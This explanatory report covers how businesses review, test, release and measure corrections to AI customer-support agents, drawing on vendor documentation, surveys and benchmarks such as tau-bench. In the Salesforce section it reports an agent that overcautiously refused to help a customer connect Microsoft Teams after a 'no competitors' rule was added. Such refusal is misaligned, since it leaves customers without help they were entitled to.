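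If someone edits the same text while a proposal is pending, the approval may fail. The reviewer then has to reject the proposal and start a new session. This precaution is sensible because the comparison no longer matches the text the proposal would change.

The same button approves a memory about gift orders, which affects a few conversations, and a new sentence in the system prompt, which goes into all of them. AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends matching the amount of review to the kind of change and its effect on the business, so that a harmless change of wording goes through quickly. But a change of wording can also change the policy, as it did in Sher's simplified handoff rule.

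Sierra automates more of the process. Its Explorer tool searches customer conversations for problems, such as questions the agent handles badly or points where customers give up, and its Ghostwriter tool drafts fixes. According to Sierra's *Ghostwriter*, the tool also writes and runs simulated conversations to test each change, diagnoses any failures and proposes the next change. People review the result before it goes live.

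Sierra launched Ghostwriter in March 2026 and published comments from two customers three months later in *How customer teams became agent builders*. A manager at Tilt said the team no longer has to review conversations and work out what went wrong, because it can "just ask Ghostwriter". A vice president at Minted said staff still review the agent's responses constantly, but can now launch improvements in real time that once took days or weeks of coordination. Sierra gives no figures on how often the fixes worked.

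### What the person approving still has to check

When an AI selects the problem, writes the fix and runs the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose a shop stops requiring customers to return broken goods for a refund, and the AI applies this to every refund. It drafts the instruction "Customers don't need to return items to get a refund", then writes a test that the agent passes if it doesn't ask for the item back. The agent passes, and the shop starts refunding customers for unwanted shoes without requiring them to send the shoes back.

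To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the draft with something the AI didn't write, in this case the shop's returns policy. Reading the original conversation also helps, since the agent may have been right, as does adding a test about the unwanted shoes. These checks don't reveal problems that the AI failed to select, which is another reason to keep reading random samples.

There seems to be little published evidence on how carefully people review AI-drafted corrections to support agents. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. The shop's draft omits the words "if they arrived broken", and a comparison of old and new text can't highlight words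 that appear in neither.

Clinicians seem to check AI drafts before approving them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes pilots in which AI drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all of them needed edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected details such as names and doses.

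People who review changes to support agents may be less careful than doctors who edit replies, because their task is more abstract. A doctor usually knows something about the patient and is answering one person, while someone who approves a standing instruction has to imagine hundreds of future conversations. Editing a clinical note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, but approving a proposal in Slack can take seconds. A business could check how long its approvals take, since a reviewer who approves thirty proposals in ten minutes probably isn't comparing them with the policy.

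Some businesses will want a second person to approve each change. Sierra's *Release governance* describes a process that starts with automatic checks for faults such as conflicting instructions, or a prompt that mentions a tool the agent can't use. The business can then require simulations to pass, followed by approval from a particular person, such as a compliance officer, who can comment on individual lines and ask for changes. Sierra says that automatic checks "can't tell you whether a change should ship".

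### From an annotated conversation to a regression test

Sierra's platform can turn any conversation a reviewer has annotated into a test. In a talk in February 2025, Zack Reneau-Wedeen of Sierra gave the example of a clothing shop's agent that gives a customer the wrong stock information, perhaps because it missed a warehouse or a request to one timed out. A member of the shop's team reports the problem, the report leads to a test, and the team releases a new version once the test passes.

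Ada's *Simulations* explains in detail what such a test contains. For the broken parcel, it might look like this:

| Part of the test | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Opening message | "My vase arrived in pieces. Can I get my money back?" |
| Simulated customer | Wants a refund for order 5521, gives the order number when asked, and has already thrown the vase away |
| Imitation back-end systems | Order 5521 is a €40 vase, delivered yesterday; the refund tool accepts refunds for broken goods without a return |
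| Pass criteria | The agent does not ask for the vase back; the agent confirms a refund of "€40" |

A language model plays the customer and talks to the agent for up to 40 turns. An AI judge then marks each criterion as passed or failed and explains why.

The imitation systems keep the test the same each time. A real order would age, and after a month an agent that correctly enforced a 30-day limit would fail the test. Imitations also prevent the test from having real effects. In Ada's simulations, tools that connect to the business's systems are live by default, so a refund test could pay out real money. Ada advises businesses to use imitations for any tool that creates, changes or cancels records. The imitation also has to reproduce the original fault. If the stock error came from a request that timed out, an imitation warehouse system that always responds will let the faulty agent pass.

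The second pass criterion matters because an agent could meet the first by handing off the conversation immediately. Ada recommends putting one idea in each criterion and quoting any value that must be exact.

Salesforce's test centre can test an agent without simulating a customer. It gives the agent the first part of a saved conversation and compares only the next reply with an expected one, as Martinez (2025) explains in *Automate Multi-Turn Agent Testing with Conversation History in Agentforce*. In one example, a guest has asked whether a cat can come to a resort, and the test checks that the agent remembers its answer. Google Cloud offers both simulated-customer tests and "golden" tests, which compare the agent's behaviour with a fixed ideal conversation. It recommends the golden tests for regression testing.

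A replay always takes the agent to the point of the original error. But if a later correction changes how the agent opens conversations, the replay still contains the old opening and may test a situation that no longer occurs. A simulated customer can respond to the new opening, but the conversation may never reach the point where the agent used to go wrong. It makes sense to keep both kinds of test for an expensive error.

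Running a new test several times before making the correction is also worthwhile, because an agent that makes the error only occasionally will often pass even without the correction.

### "Never makes the same mistake twice"

Sierra states that regression tests made from annotated conversations ensure that an agent "never makes the same mistake twice". This is too strong, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The formula for random samples, rearranged, gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n passes in a row at 95% confidence:

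p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The true failure rate after ten passes may well be much lower, but the test can't show that. Reneau-Wedeen seems aware of the problem, since in the same talk he described the frustration of building something with AI that works five times in a row and fails on the sixth.

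Repeated runs soon use up a business's testing capacity. Ada's standard limits are 1,000 saved tests and 3,000 simulations a day, so a business with 1,000 tests would need more than three days to run each one ten times. Most businesses will probably run each test once and repeat only those that check for errors that cost money.

Random failures also become more of a problem as the number of tests grows. If the agent passes each of 100 tests 99% of the time, it will pass all of them in only 37% of full runs. A team that can't release until every test passes will be tempted to rerun failed tests until they pass. This hides real errors, because an agent that makes a mistake half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Setting a minimum pass rate in advance and counting every run is better.

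The test also covers only one version of the problem. The agent may pass the test with the smashed vase and still ask a customer to return a kettle with a cracked lid, or misunderstand a customer whose sister received the broken gift. Such failures are especially likely if someone revised the correction until it passed that test. The reviewer can write several variants and hold some back to test the finished correction.

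Some tests will also need correcting. A test written before the shop changed its returns policy may require the agent to ask for broken goods back, so an agent that follows the new rule will fail it. Whoever updates the returns article should therefore also check the tests for the old rule.

Even so, a large set of tests is valuable. If an old error returns in every conversation, a single run will catch it, provided the AI judge recognises it. A single run will probably miss an error that returns in one conversation out of five, but if the business runs the test before each of ten releases, it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reneau-Wedeen says that an agent's test set can grow from a handful at launch to thousands, far more than anyone could try by hand.

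The business can also rerun the whole set of tests when the vendor replaces the language model, because the new model may bring back many old errors at once. Sierra says it runs every live customer's regression tests when it upgrades its platform. A fairer version of Sierra's claim would be that when an agent repeats a known mistake, someone usually notices before long.

### Saving before testing at Ada

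Ada has changed the order in which reviewers save and test coaching. Under its 2025 instructions, the reviewer wrote a correction, clicked "Validate" to see how the agent would have replied, and clicked "Save" once the reply looked right. The preview worked only for coaching that changed a message. To test a correction that made the agent hand off or run a tool, the reviewer had to save it and recreate the situation in a test conversation.

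On 31 March 2026, Ada replaced the preview with a "Test AI Agent" button. *Background Noise Cancellation for Voice*, the release note that announced the change, tells reviewers to save the coaching before testing it. The advantage is that the button works for every kind of coaching.

Customers can probably encounter a correction before the reviewer has tested it. In Ada's current instructions, clicking "Save" adds the coaching to the agent's memory. Ada's *propose_change* describes the timing more explicitly, for a tool that AI assistants used to edit Ada agents. Coaching added with that tool took effect on the live agent immediately unless someone changed a setting, while new articles and custom instructions started switched off.

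The risk during a quick test is small. Suppose an agent has 6,000 conversations a day and a correction applies to 2% of them. About 20 conversations will start during a five-minute test, and most likely none of them will use the correction. If the reviewer saves the correction on Friday evening and tests it on Monday morning, it could affect more than 300 conversations.

Ada has since built a safer route, but only for changes made through an AI assistant. The assistant connects to Ada through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. Ada's August release note, *MCP* (2026), says that these edits no longer go live when saved. They go into a change set, a group of draft edits that the business can test while customers keep talking to the old version. The business can now view change sets in the dashboard, but it still creates and releases them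 through the assistant. Coaching typed into the dashboard skips this draft stage.

A person must approve every change set before it is released, but testing it is optional. Morgan's heading "Change sets, so nothing ships untested" is therefore wrong, and the same article later says that people test the edits "if you choose to".

Ada's *Interactive Testing* describes another option, which is to restrict a change to test sessions, test it there, and then release it to everyone. Ada doesn't say whether this works for coaching, so a reviewer who needs to test coaching before customers encounter it should probably use a change set.

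### Releases and rollback

If a correction turns out badly, the business may want to return to an earlier version of the agent, which is called a rollback. Sierra supports this by saving each release as a fixed copy of the agent's code, prompts and knowledge, along with the version of the language model it uses. Restoring the whole copy is quick and avoids mixing old and new parts, but it also brings back old facts. If the shop returns to last month's release because of a bad instruction about tone, it also restores last month's returns article, and the agent starts asking customers to send back broken goods again.

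Some saved versions leave out parts of the agent. ElevenLabs' *Agent versioning* describes an optional feature that saves the agent's prompt, model settings and knowledge base after each change. It records which custom tools the agent uses but not the tools themselves. If an engineer changes the refund tool on Tuesday and the business later restores Monday's version of the agent, the agent will still use Tuesday's refund tool.

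Ada lets a business undo one change set at a time. This creates a second change set with the opposite edits, which the business can test and must then approve, according to Ada's *edit_agent_behavior*. Undoing a change this way takes longer than switching to an old copy, but it leaves unrelated corrections in place. However, it overwrites any later edits to the same articles or instructions, and it is available for only 90 days. For larger changes, businesses can also export most of the agent's configuration as a file and restore it later.

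One reviewer can also accidentally overwrite another's work. Suppose a reviewer drafts a new version of the returns article on Monday, and a colleague corrects the live article on Tuesday. Releasing the draft on Wednesday may erase that correction. Ada warns the reviewer and shows the current text, but allows the release.

A rollback changes only later conversations, so the business still has to put right any earlier wrong answers and refunds.

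### Trying a change on some customers

A business can limit the damage from a bad change by releasing each change to a small share of customers first. ElevenLabs suggests starting with 5 to 10% of conversations, then moving to 25%, 50% and 100% if the results hold up. Ada lets a business set a percentage and a maximum number of conversations, and compare the results with those of conversations without the change. Sierra separates gradual releases, which are meant to catch problems, from experiments, which compare versions to find the best-performing one.

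A small trial can reveal serious damage, such as an agent that suddenly hands off half its conversations, but it is much less useful for judging a single correction. Suppose a business tries a change on 500 conversations while another 4,500 continue as before, and the agent normally resolves 70% of them. The difference in resolution rate between the two groups has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If 1% of customers write about broken goods, the trial will include about five of them. The reviewer would learn more from reading those five conversations than from the resolution rate, which might count a customer who agreed to post back a broken vase as a success.

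## How companies run the loop and what it has been shown to achieve

Vendors ask businesses to spend fairly little time correcting an agent. Gorgias' *Coach AI Agent with feedback* recommends spending at least one hour a week reviewing responses, and more just after launch. It also suggests spending an hour a week on conversations the agent handed off. In one example, the agent told a customer that changing the address on an order should be possible, then handed off the conversation because nobody had set up an action for it.

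A reviewer who spends two minutes per conversation can read 30 in an hour. If an error occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including it. Reviewing handed-off conversations finds problems faster, but it mostly reveals what the agent couldn't do, since a confident wrong answer rarely ends in a handoff.

### Reviewers and their routines

Atlassian's AI support manager reviews conversations, coaches the agent, manages its versions, looks for missing help articles and tests new versions on up to 50 questions. Atlassian describes the role as an evolution of existing support work rather than a new position. Customers get a new version only after someone publishes it. If the administrator who configures the agent takes on this role, as Atlassian suggests, one person may write, test and release a correction.

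In a small business there may be nobody else. Keren (2026), in *What’s your Fin QA process?*, asked Intercom's user forum for a routine that a one-woman team could manage. Christopher Boerger, another user, suggested spending 30 minutes a week on five conversations that had a low score, an unexpected handoff or a common topic that Fin handled badly. Someone else later added four yes-or-no questions for each conversation:

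- Did Fin answer the question the customer asked?
- Was the answer right, and from a reliable source?
- Should Fin have handed off, and did it?
- Did the customer come back within a few days about the same topic?

The last question is especially useful because it finds conversations that Fin's reports wrongly count as resolved.

Boerger, who blames missing or outdated content for about 80% of failures, goes too far in recommending that every failure be treated as a content gap. In the retail failures that Barke and colleagues labelled, the agent had the shop's policy from the start and often failed to ask for a missing detail. A reviewer who expects a content gap may write another article for an agent that already had the right one. Luka Dujmovic's advice to Audrey (2026), in *What is your daily routine to boost Fin AI performance?*, is safer. Dujmovic compares the expected outcome with the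 actual one and classifies the error before changing any content.

Larger companies divide the work among specialized roles and teams. According to Fin, Intercom's support team created the roles of knowledge manager and conversation designer, and a separate department to train and improve the agent. Staff also get time away from customers to write and review content. At the food-delivery company DoorDash, product teams turn requirements into scoring criteria, operations staff annotate conversations, and engineers supply the data and AI judges, according to a conference summary from AI Engineer (2026).

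### Salesforce, DoorDash and Nubank

Salesforce put its agent on its own help site in autumn 2024. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, only 10% of logged-in users had access in the first week. That produced fewer than 150 conversations, which the team read by hand. When customers asked for help with their "live chat" or mentioned a product such as Digital Engagement, the agent treated the message as a request for a person. After the agent recommended a competitor's product, the team instructed it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams.

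The team replaced that rule with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. Salesforce says this fixed the refusals, but the instruction doesn't cover cases where the customer's interest is different. The agent also cited release notes from 2018, so the team deleted content that nobody had used for a year. This is a crude test, because an article about a rare problem can go unused for a year and still be correct.

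Salesforce's *You're Live with Agentforce* describes the later routine. The team checks for errors every 15 minutes and reviews usage, resolution rates and missing content every week, with a broader review every month. An AI judge scores answers for completeness, relevance and correctness.

Gong and Bamba (2026) explain in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* that DoorDash used to test changes to its chatbot by releasing them to a small share of users, often 1%, and reading the transcripts to decide whether they were safe. Now a language model simulates customers based on real transcripts, and an AI judge scores the conversations before launch. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers still often find a problem by reading support cases, then build a judge to detect it and check that judge against human ratings.

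To validate the simulator, DoorDash compared 302 simulated conversations with 175 real ones about order status. The agent escalated 46% of the simulated conversations and 44% of the real ones. With samples of this size, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true rates could plausibly differ by as much as 11 points. The company also cut invented statements by 90% in simulations, but Gong and Bamba don't report a figure for real customers.

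Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, has the strictest process of the three. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts in each subject revise separate parts of the agent's instructions, each with its own version number. AI judges score each new version on real or simulated conversations. A version that does at least as well as the current one goes to an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one.

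### Surveys and audits of deployed agents

Few companies seem to be this systematic. Pan and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use in 2025. Of the 31 who answered a question on evaluation, which allowed multiple answers, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few responses, the true figure for human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Many respondents also came from the researchers' own networks, and the survey covered many fields besides customer service.

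Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as human staff or older software, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. In the 20 interviews, 15 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on split tests, user feedback and monitoring. All the interviewed teams that used AI judges also had people review the output.

Pan and colleagues also found signs that corrections accumulate. About 12% of 33 agents had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggested that such prompts grow as teams add exceptions and policy rules.

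Public audits of customer-service agents seem to be rare, but Canada's Auditor General tested one in 2025. The tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions accurately, while other public AI tools answered five, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Charlie followed fixed rules at the time, so its result is weak evidence about agents built on language models. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that the agency's human staff did even worse, with fewer than one in five callers getting an accurate answer to questions about personal income tax.

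Charlie had at one point scored 70% in the agency's own tests, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). A chatbot that accurate would get two or fewer of six random questions right about 7% of the time, so the audit casts doubt on the agency's figure but doesn't refute it. In November 2025, the agency switched to a generative version that had scored about 90% before release. The agency could not say how many questions from the public the new version had answered correctly.

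### Customer stories and controlled comparisons

Most published results come from vendors' customer stories, which rarely include a comparison group. Atlassian reports that Leadership Circle, a leadership-development company, reached a 71% AI resolution rate and cut manually handled tickets by 65%. But Leadership Circle also moved its help articles and support tickets to a new platform, so nobody can tell how much coaching contributed.

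A manager noticed about 700 tickets a month about login problems and asked Atlassian's AI assistant whether the existing help article would solve them. The assistant estimated that it would solve only 25%, then wrote a new article from human support staff's answers. Atlassian says this saves 1,200 staff hours a year. For that to be true, the new article would have to prevent all 8,400 yearly tickets if each took nearly nine minutes of staff time, or half of them if each took about 17.

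Salesforce claims a resolution rate of about 85%, but customers on its site choose whether to use the agent, and those with harder questions may avoid it. Intercom's support team started with a resolution rate above 25% and says Fin now automates 83% of its support volume. Intercom's two figures measure different things, because the resolution rate leaves out conversations that didn't involve Fin. The underlying models have also improved a great deal since Fin's launch, independently of the team's corrections.

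The results that businesses report themselves can be more modest. Thomas (2026), in *An Open Letter to Intercom (the creators of Fin)*, reports results from Bonusly, a maker of employee-reward software, two months after it fully adopted Fin. The agent took part in 71% of email and chat questions and resolved about 43% of those, or roughly 31% of the total. Thomas believes Fin could resolve 80% if it could read the company's code and use several tools in a row. Bonusly changes its product dozens of times a day, so its help articles keep going out of date.

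In *Feeding Fin Conversation Transcripts to other internal AI Tools*, Trevor (2026) makes the claim that comes closest to a test of coaching. Each week, Trevor gave low-scoring conversations to another AI tool and asked how Fin could do better. After more than 20 new pieces of guidance in three weeks, Fin's resolution rate had risen by 6% to just over 54%. The guidance may well have helped, but easier questions that month or an update to Fin could also have raised the rate.

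Nubank's split tests are much better evidence. Customer satisfaction rose for all five agents that Gupta and colleagues describe, and the share of requests settled without staff rose for four. The card-delivery agent's satisfaction score, based on a survey of how likely customers are to recommend the service, rose by 37 percentage points but was still 10 points below the score for expert human staff. The new versions combined many changes to instructions and tools, so the results support the process as a whole but don't show what any single correction achieved.

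*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for an agent in a randomised experiment at Alibaba. In August 2024, about half of 647 support staff supervised an agent that took over routine conversations, while the others handled every conversation themselves. Routine conversations became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within a week, but ratings of these conversations fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale.

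Staff who supervised the agent received slightly higher ratings in the conversations they still handled alone, probably because they had more attention to spare. These conversations made up 94% of the total, and the overall rating didn't detectably change. The experiment used technology that is now old, and it measured the effect of introducing an agent, not of correcting one. But it shows that a business can miss part of the effect if it measures only the agent's own conversations.

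### Before-and-after figures

Ada promised in its May 2025 documentation that reviewers would "soon" see how each piece of coaching affected automated resolution. In November 2026, Ada still listed these metrics as not yet available, so a business has to measure the effect itself.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* recommends comparing metrics before and after each change, which it describes as the step teams most often skip. The comparison is simple, but it exaggerates the benefit if the business coaches the agent on its worst-performing topics.

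Suppose an agent handles 50 topics with 100 conversations a month each, and its true resolution rate is 60% on all of them. The five worst topics in any month will average about 52% by chance alone. If a reviewer coaches those five and the coaching does nothing, they will still average about 60% the next month, which the report will show as a gain of about eight points.

Real topics differ in difficulty, so only part of a bad score is bad luck. A topic's expected rate next month, without any correction, is roughly

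expected rate = μ + ρ(x − μ), with ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the topic's rate this month, μ is the average over all topics, τ is the standard deviation of the topics' true rates and σ is the standard deviation due to chance. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a topic that scored 40% on 100 conversations will average about 44% next month. With only 25 conversations, it will average about 50%, and that 10-point rise could be mistaken for the effect of a very successful correction.

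A business can avoid this by choosing at random which topics to coach. If it has time for five, it can list the ten worst, coach a random five and leave the others alone for a month. Both groups will recover from bad luck equally on average, so a difference between them is better evidence that the coaching worked. The comparison also controls for changes that would affect both groups, such as a new model or a busy season.

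### The size of a split test

A split test measures a correction more directly. The business should assign customers rather than conversations at random, so that a customer who writes twice gets the same version both times. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the resolution rates without and with the correction. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. For a rise from 60% to 62%, the result is

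n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2356) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300

| Resolution rate rises from 60% to | Conversations in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 61% | 37,500 |
| 62% | 9,300 |
| 65% | 1,500 |
| 70% | 350 |

A business with 500 conversations a week would need about 37 weeks to detect the rise to 62%.

Most corrections affect far fewer conversations. Suppose one applies to 2% of them and raises their resolution rate from 40% to 60%. The overall rate rises by only 0.4 points, and a test would need about 235,000 conversations per group to detect that change. If the business counts only the conversations the correction applies to, it needs about 94 per group, which means starting with about 4,700 per group before filtering. The system has to identify these conversations the same way in both groups. If the correction is stored as a memory, the system could run the memory search for every customer but withhold the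 result from the control group.

Counting the error itself is even more efficient. If the agent asks customers to return broken goods in half of the relevant conversations and the correction cuts this to 5%, fewer than 20 relevant conversations per group are usually enough to show the improvement. Someone has to read them, preferably without knowing which version of the agent the customer had.

Testing many corrections also raises the chance of a false positive. If a business tests 20 corrections that have no effect at the 5% significance level, on average one will appear to have an effect.

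### How resolution rates rise while answers get worse

A steadily rising resolution rate often means a business is on the right track, as Intercom tells businesses, but the rate can also rise because the vendor changes the definition. Intercom did this in summer 2026, when it stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher gives the example of a business with 1,000 conversations, where Fin was active in 750, could answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change in definition raises that business's resolution rate from 33% (250/750) to 50% (250/500).

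The new definition is a fairer measure of Fin's answers, but a business can now raise the rate by handing off difficult topics. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations are about billing, and Fin resolves 20 of those. If the business tells Fin to hand off every billing question, the rate rises to 230/400, or 57.5%, although Fin resolves 20 fewer conversations. Fin's automation rate, the share of all conversations it resolves, would fall from 25% to 23%, so a business should look at both rates.

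Zendesk also changed its formula for the automated resolution rate in May 2026. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes verified resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from contained ones, where the agent handled the request without staff or any follow-up. The rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes both. If an agent has 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, its rate rises from 40% to 60%. Zendesk recalculates up to two years of past data, but a figure copied into a presentation before the change is not comparable with the new ones.

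Corrections can raise the rate and make answers worse at the same time. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent hands off too often and instructs it to try harder to answer:

| Outcome of 1,000 conversations | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 550 | 560 |
| Wrong answer, customer leaves | 50 | 140 |
| Handoff | 400 | 300 |
| Resolution rate | 60% | 70% |

If the system counts customers who leave as successes, the success rate rises by ten points while wrong answers nearly triple. Zendesk acknowledges that some platforms count abandoned chats as resolutions.

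The Alibaba experiment also suggests that customers can be unhappy with conversations that look resolved. The agent finished 3,874 conversations without help from staff. Customers rated these 0.86 points lower than similar conversations handled by people, even though they were about equally likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think the agent's communication style was probably the reason.

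Businesses can also make the opposite trade by having the agent pass hard cases and frustrated customers to staff. Gupta and colleagues point out that this usually raises the agent's satisfaction score but means it resolves fewer requests itself.

Companies can find some false resolutions by tracking repeat contacts. Osmundsen, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom to report how often customers open a new conversation after an apparent resolution, noting that even customers who confirm an answer may later find it was wrong. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* advises buyers to ask vendors how many resolved conversations the same customer reopens within a day or two.

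Counting repeat contacts still misses wrong instructions that customers follow without writing again. For example, a customer might be told to post back a broken vase when they don't need to, do so, and receive the refund. Someone has to compare the answer with the current returns policy to find that mistake.

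## How reliably a correction holds in later conversations

A correction that passes its tests can still fail in a customer's conversation weeks later. For a stored correction to work, the system has to recognise the situation and retrieve the right text, the model has to follow that text, and nothing later in the conversation can override it.

Take the memory that tells an agent to ask for the customer's country before answering a question about shipping. Its recall was 85%, so the system retrieves it in 170 of the 200 conversations that need it. If the model follows it in 95% of those, the number of conversations that still go wrong is

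200 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.95) = 38.5

or about 38. In 30 of these, the search missed the memory, and in the other eight or nine, the model had the memory but didn't follow it. A reviewer who reacts by wording the instruction more forcefully can fix only the smaller group. If customers also talk the agent out of the correction in 5% of the conversations where it would have worked, the total rises to about 47.

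Other kinds of correction don't need all of these steps. A standing instruction included in every conversation needs no search, but the model has to follow it alongside all the other instructions. A limit built into the refund tool works whether or not the model follows it, but it covers only refunds.

Even a correction that works 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of working in 20 relevant conversations in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At the 81% rate in the shipping example, the chance is about 1%. If 20 such conversations come in each week, reviewers will probably see the old error in most weeks, and one recurrence doesn't mean someone has broken the correction. Reviewers can learn more by checking whether the failures have something in common. If most of them involve gifts, a second memory will help. If the failed conversations look just like the successful ones, the model is probably following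 the text inconsistently, and the rule may belong in code.

### τ-bench and the chance of repeated success

The best-known test of this kind of consistency is *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra (2024). A language model plays customers of an online shop and an airline, and the agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any information they needed. The wording of the conversation can vary each time without affecting the correct result. This makes scoring fast and objective, although an agent that skips a required confirmation can still pass if it makes the right change.

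Yao and colleagues also introduced the measure pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts has a pass^1 of 80%, but a pass^4 of only 70/210, or 33%. Programming tests often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. By that measure, the same agent scores 100% for four attempts. A programmer can discard three bad attempts and keep the good one, but each customer of a support agent gets only one.

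In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of completing a shop task in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. This is fairly good news for reviewers, because an error that recurs in the same kind of conversation is easier to find and correct.

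In one of their smaller experiments, removing the written policy lowered GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but lowered its score on the airline tasks from 33.2% to 10.8%. The shop's rules were close to common sense, unlike the airline's. A correction that matches what the model would usually do may therefore seem very reliable in tests even if it has no effect. One that goes against common practice, such as telling customers to keep broken goods, depends much more on being retrieved and followed.

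### Results in 2026

Current models complete most of the original tasks on a single attempt. Yano, Hirako and colleagues reran the English tests while building a Japanese version (*J-tau*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87% of the airline tasks, 81% of the shop tasks and 85% of a newer set about phone problems.

They also found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the simulated customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so passing depended partly on luck. The original scoring program also left out attempts in which the model kept returning an empty or malformed answer. As a result, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but it would have scored 28.7% if those attempts had counted as failures. For the strongest models, the difference was small. A business comparing vendors by their τ-bench scores should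 at least ask which version of the tasks and scoring they used.

A harder successor measures retrieval and compliance separately. In the banking tasks that Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, created, the agent has to find the rules in about 700 documents, which also describe many of the tools it needs. These seem to be the 97 tasks that Tablan and colleagues used to test saved corrections. The best results in March 2026 were:

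| | One attempt (pass^1) | Four attempts in a row (pass^4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent searches for the documents | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Agent receives the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% when it searched for the documents and 39.7% when it received them, so it still failed about 60% of the time with the right documents. Putting the whole knowledge base into the prompt worked worse than searching, with a top score of about 12%.

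Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first (51.3%), followed by Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The benchmark doesn't report pass^k, so it is unclear whether consistency has improved as much as single-attempt success.

These scores are a pessimistic guide to how reliably a single correction holds, because the average banking task requires 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls, while the shipping correction requires one short text and one question. But the simulated customers may be easier to deal with than real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests like these. Shi and colleagues had annotators check 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task. Both can be right, because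 a simulated customer can follow its instructions and still write more clearly than most people.

### Consistency from one run to the next

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had verified, along with a set of general research tasks. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is

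consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model completed 79.5% of the airline tasks with an average consistency of 0.83, which corresponds to passing about five of the 26 tasks on some runs and failing them on others. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid capability progress brought only small gains in overall reliability, though these were larger on customer-service tasks than on general research. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model finds more ways to approach a task.

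Agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but carried them out in a different order. This can matter for a correction such as "check the delivery date before offering a refund", because an agent can do both and still break the correction by offering the refund first.

Having the agent rate its own confidence and hand off when the rating is low would catch some relapses, but many wrong answers would still come with high confidence. When GPT-5.5 rated its confidence after each airline task, a successful run had a higher rating than a failed one in 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations across all the models, which is another reason to let code handle amounts.

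### Rewording

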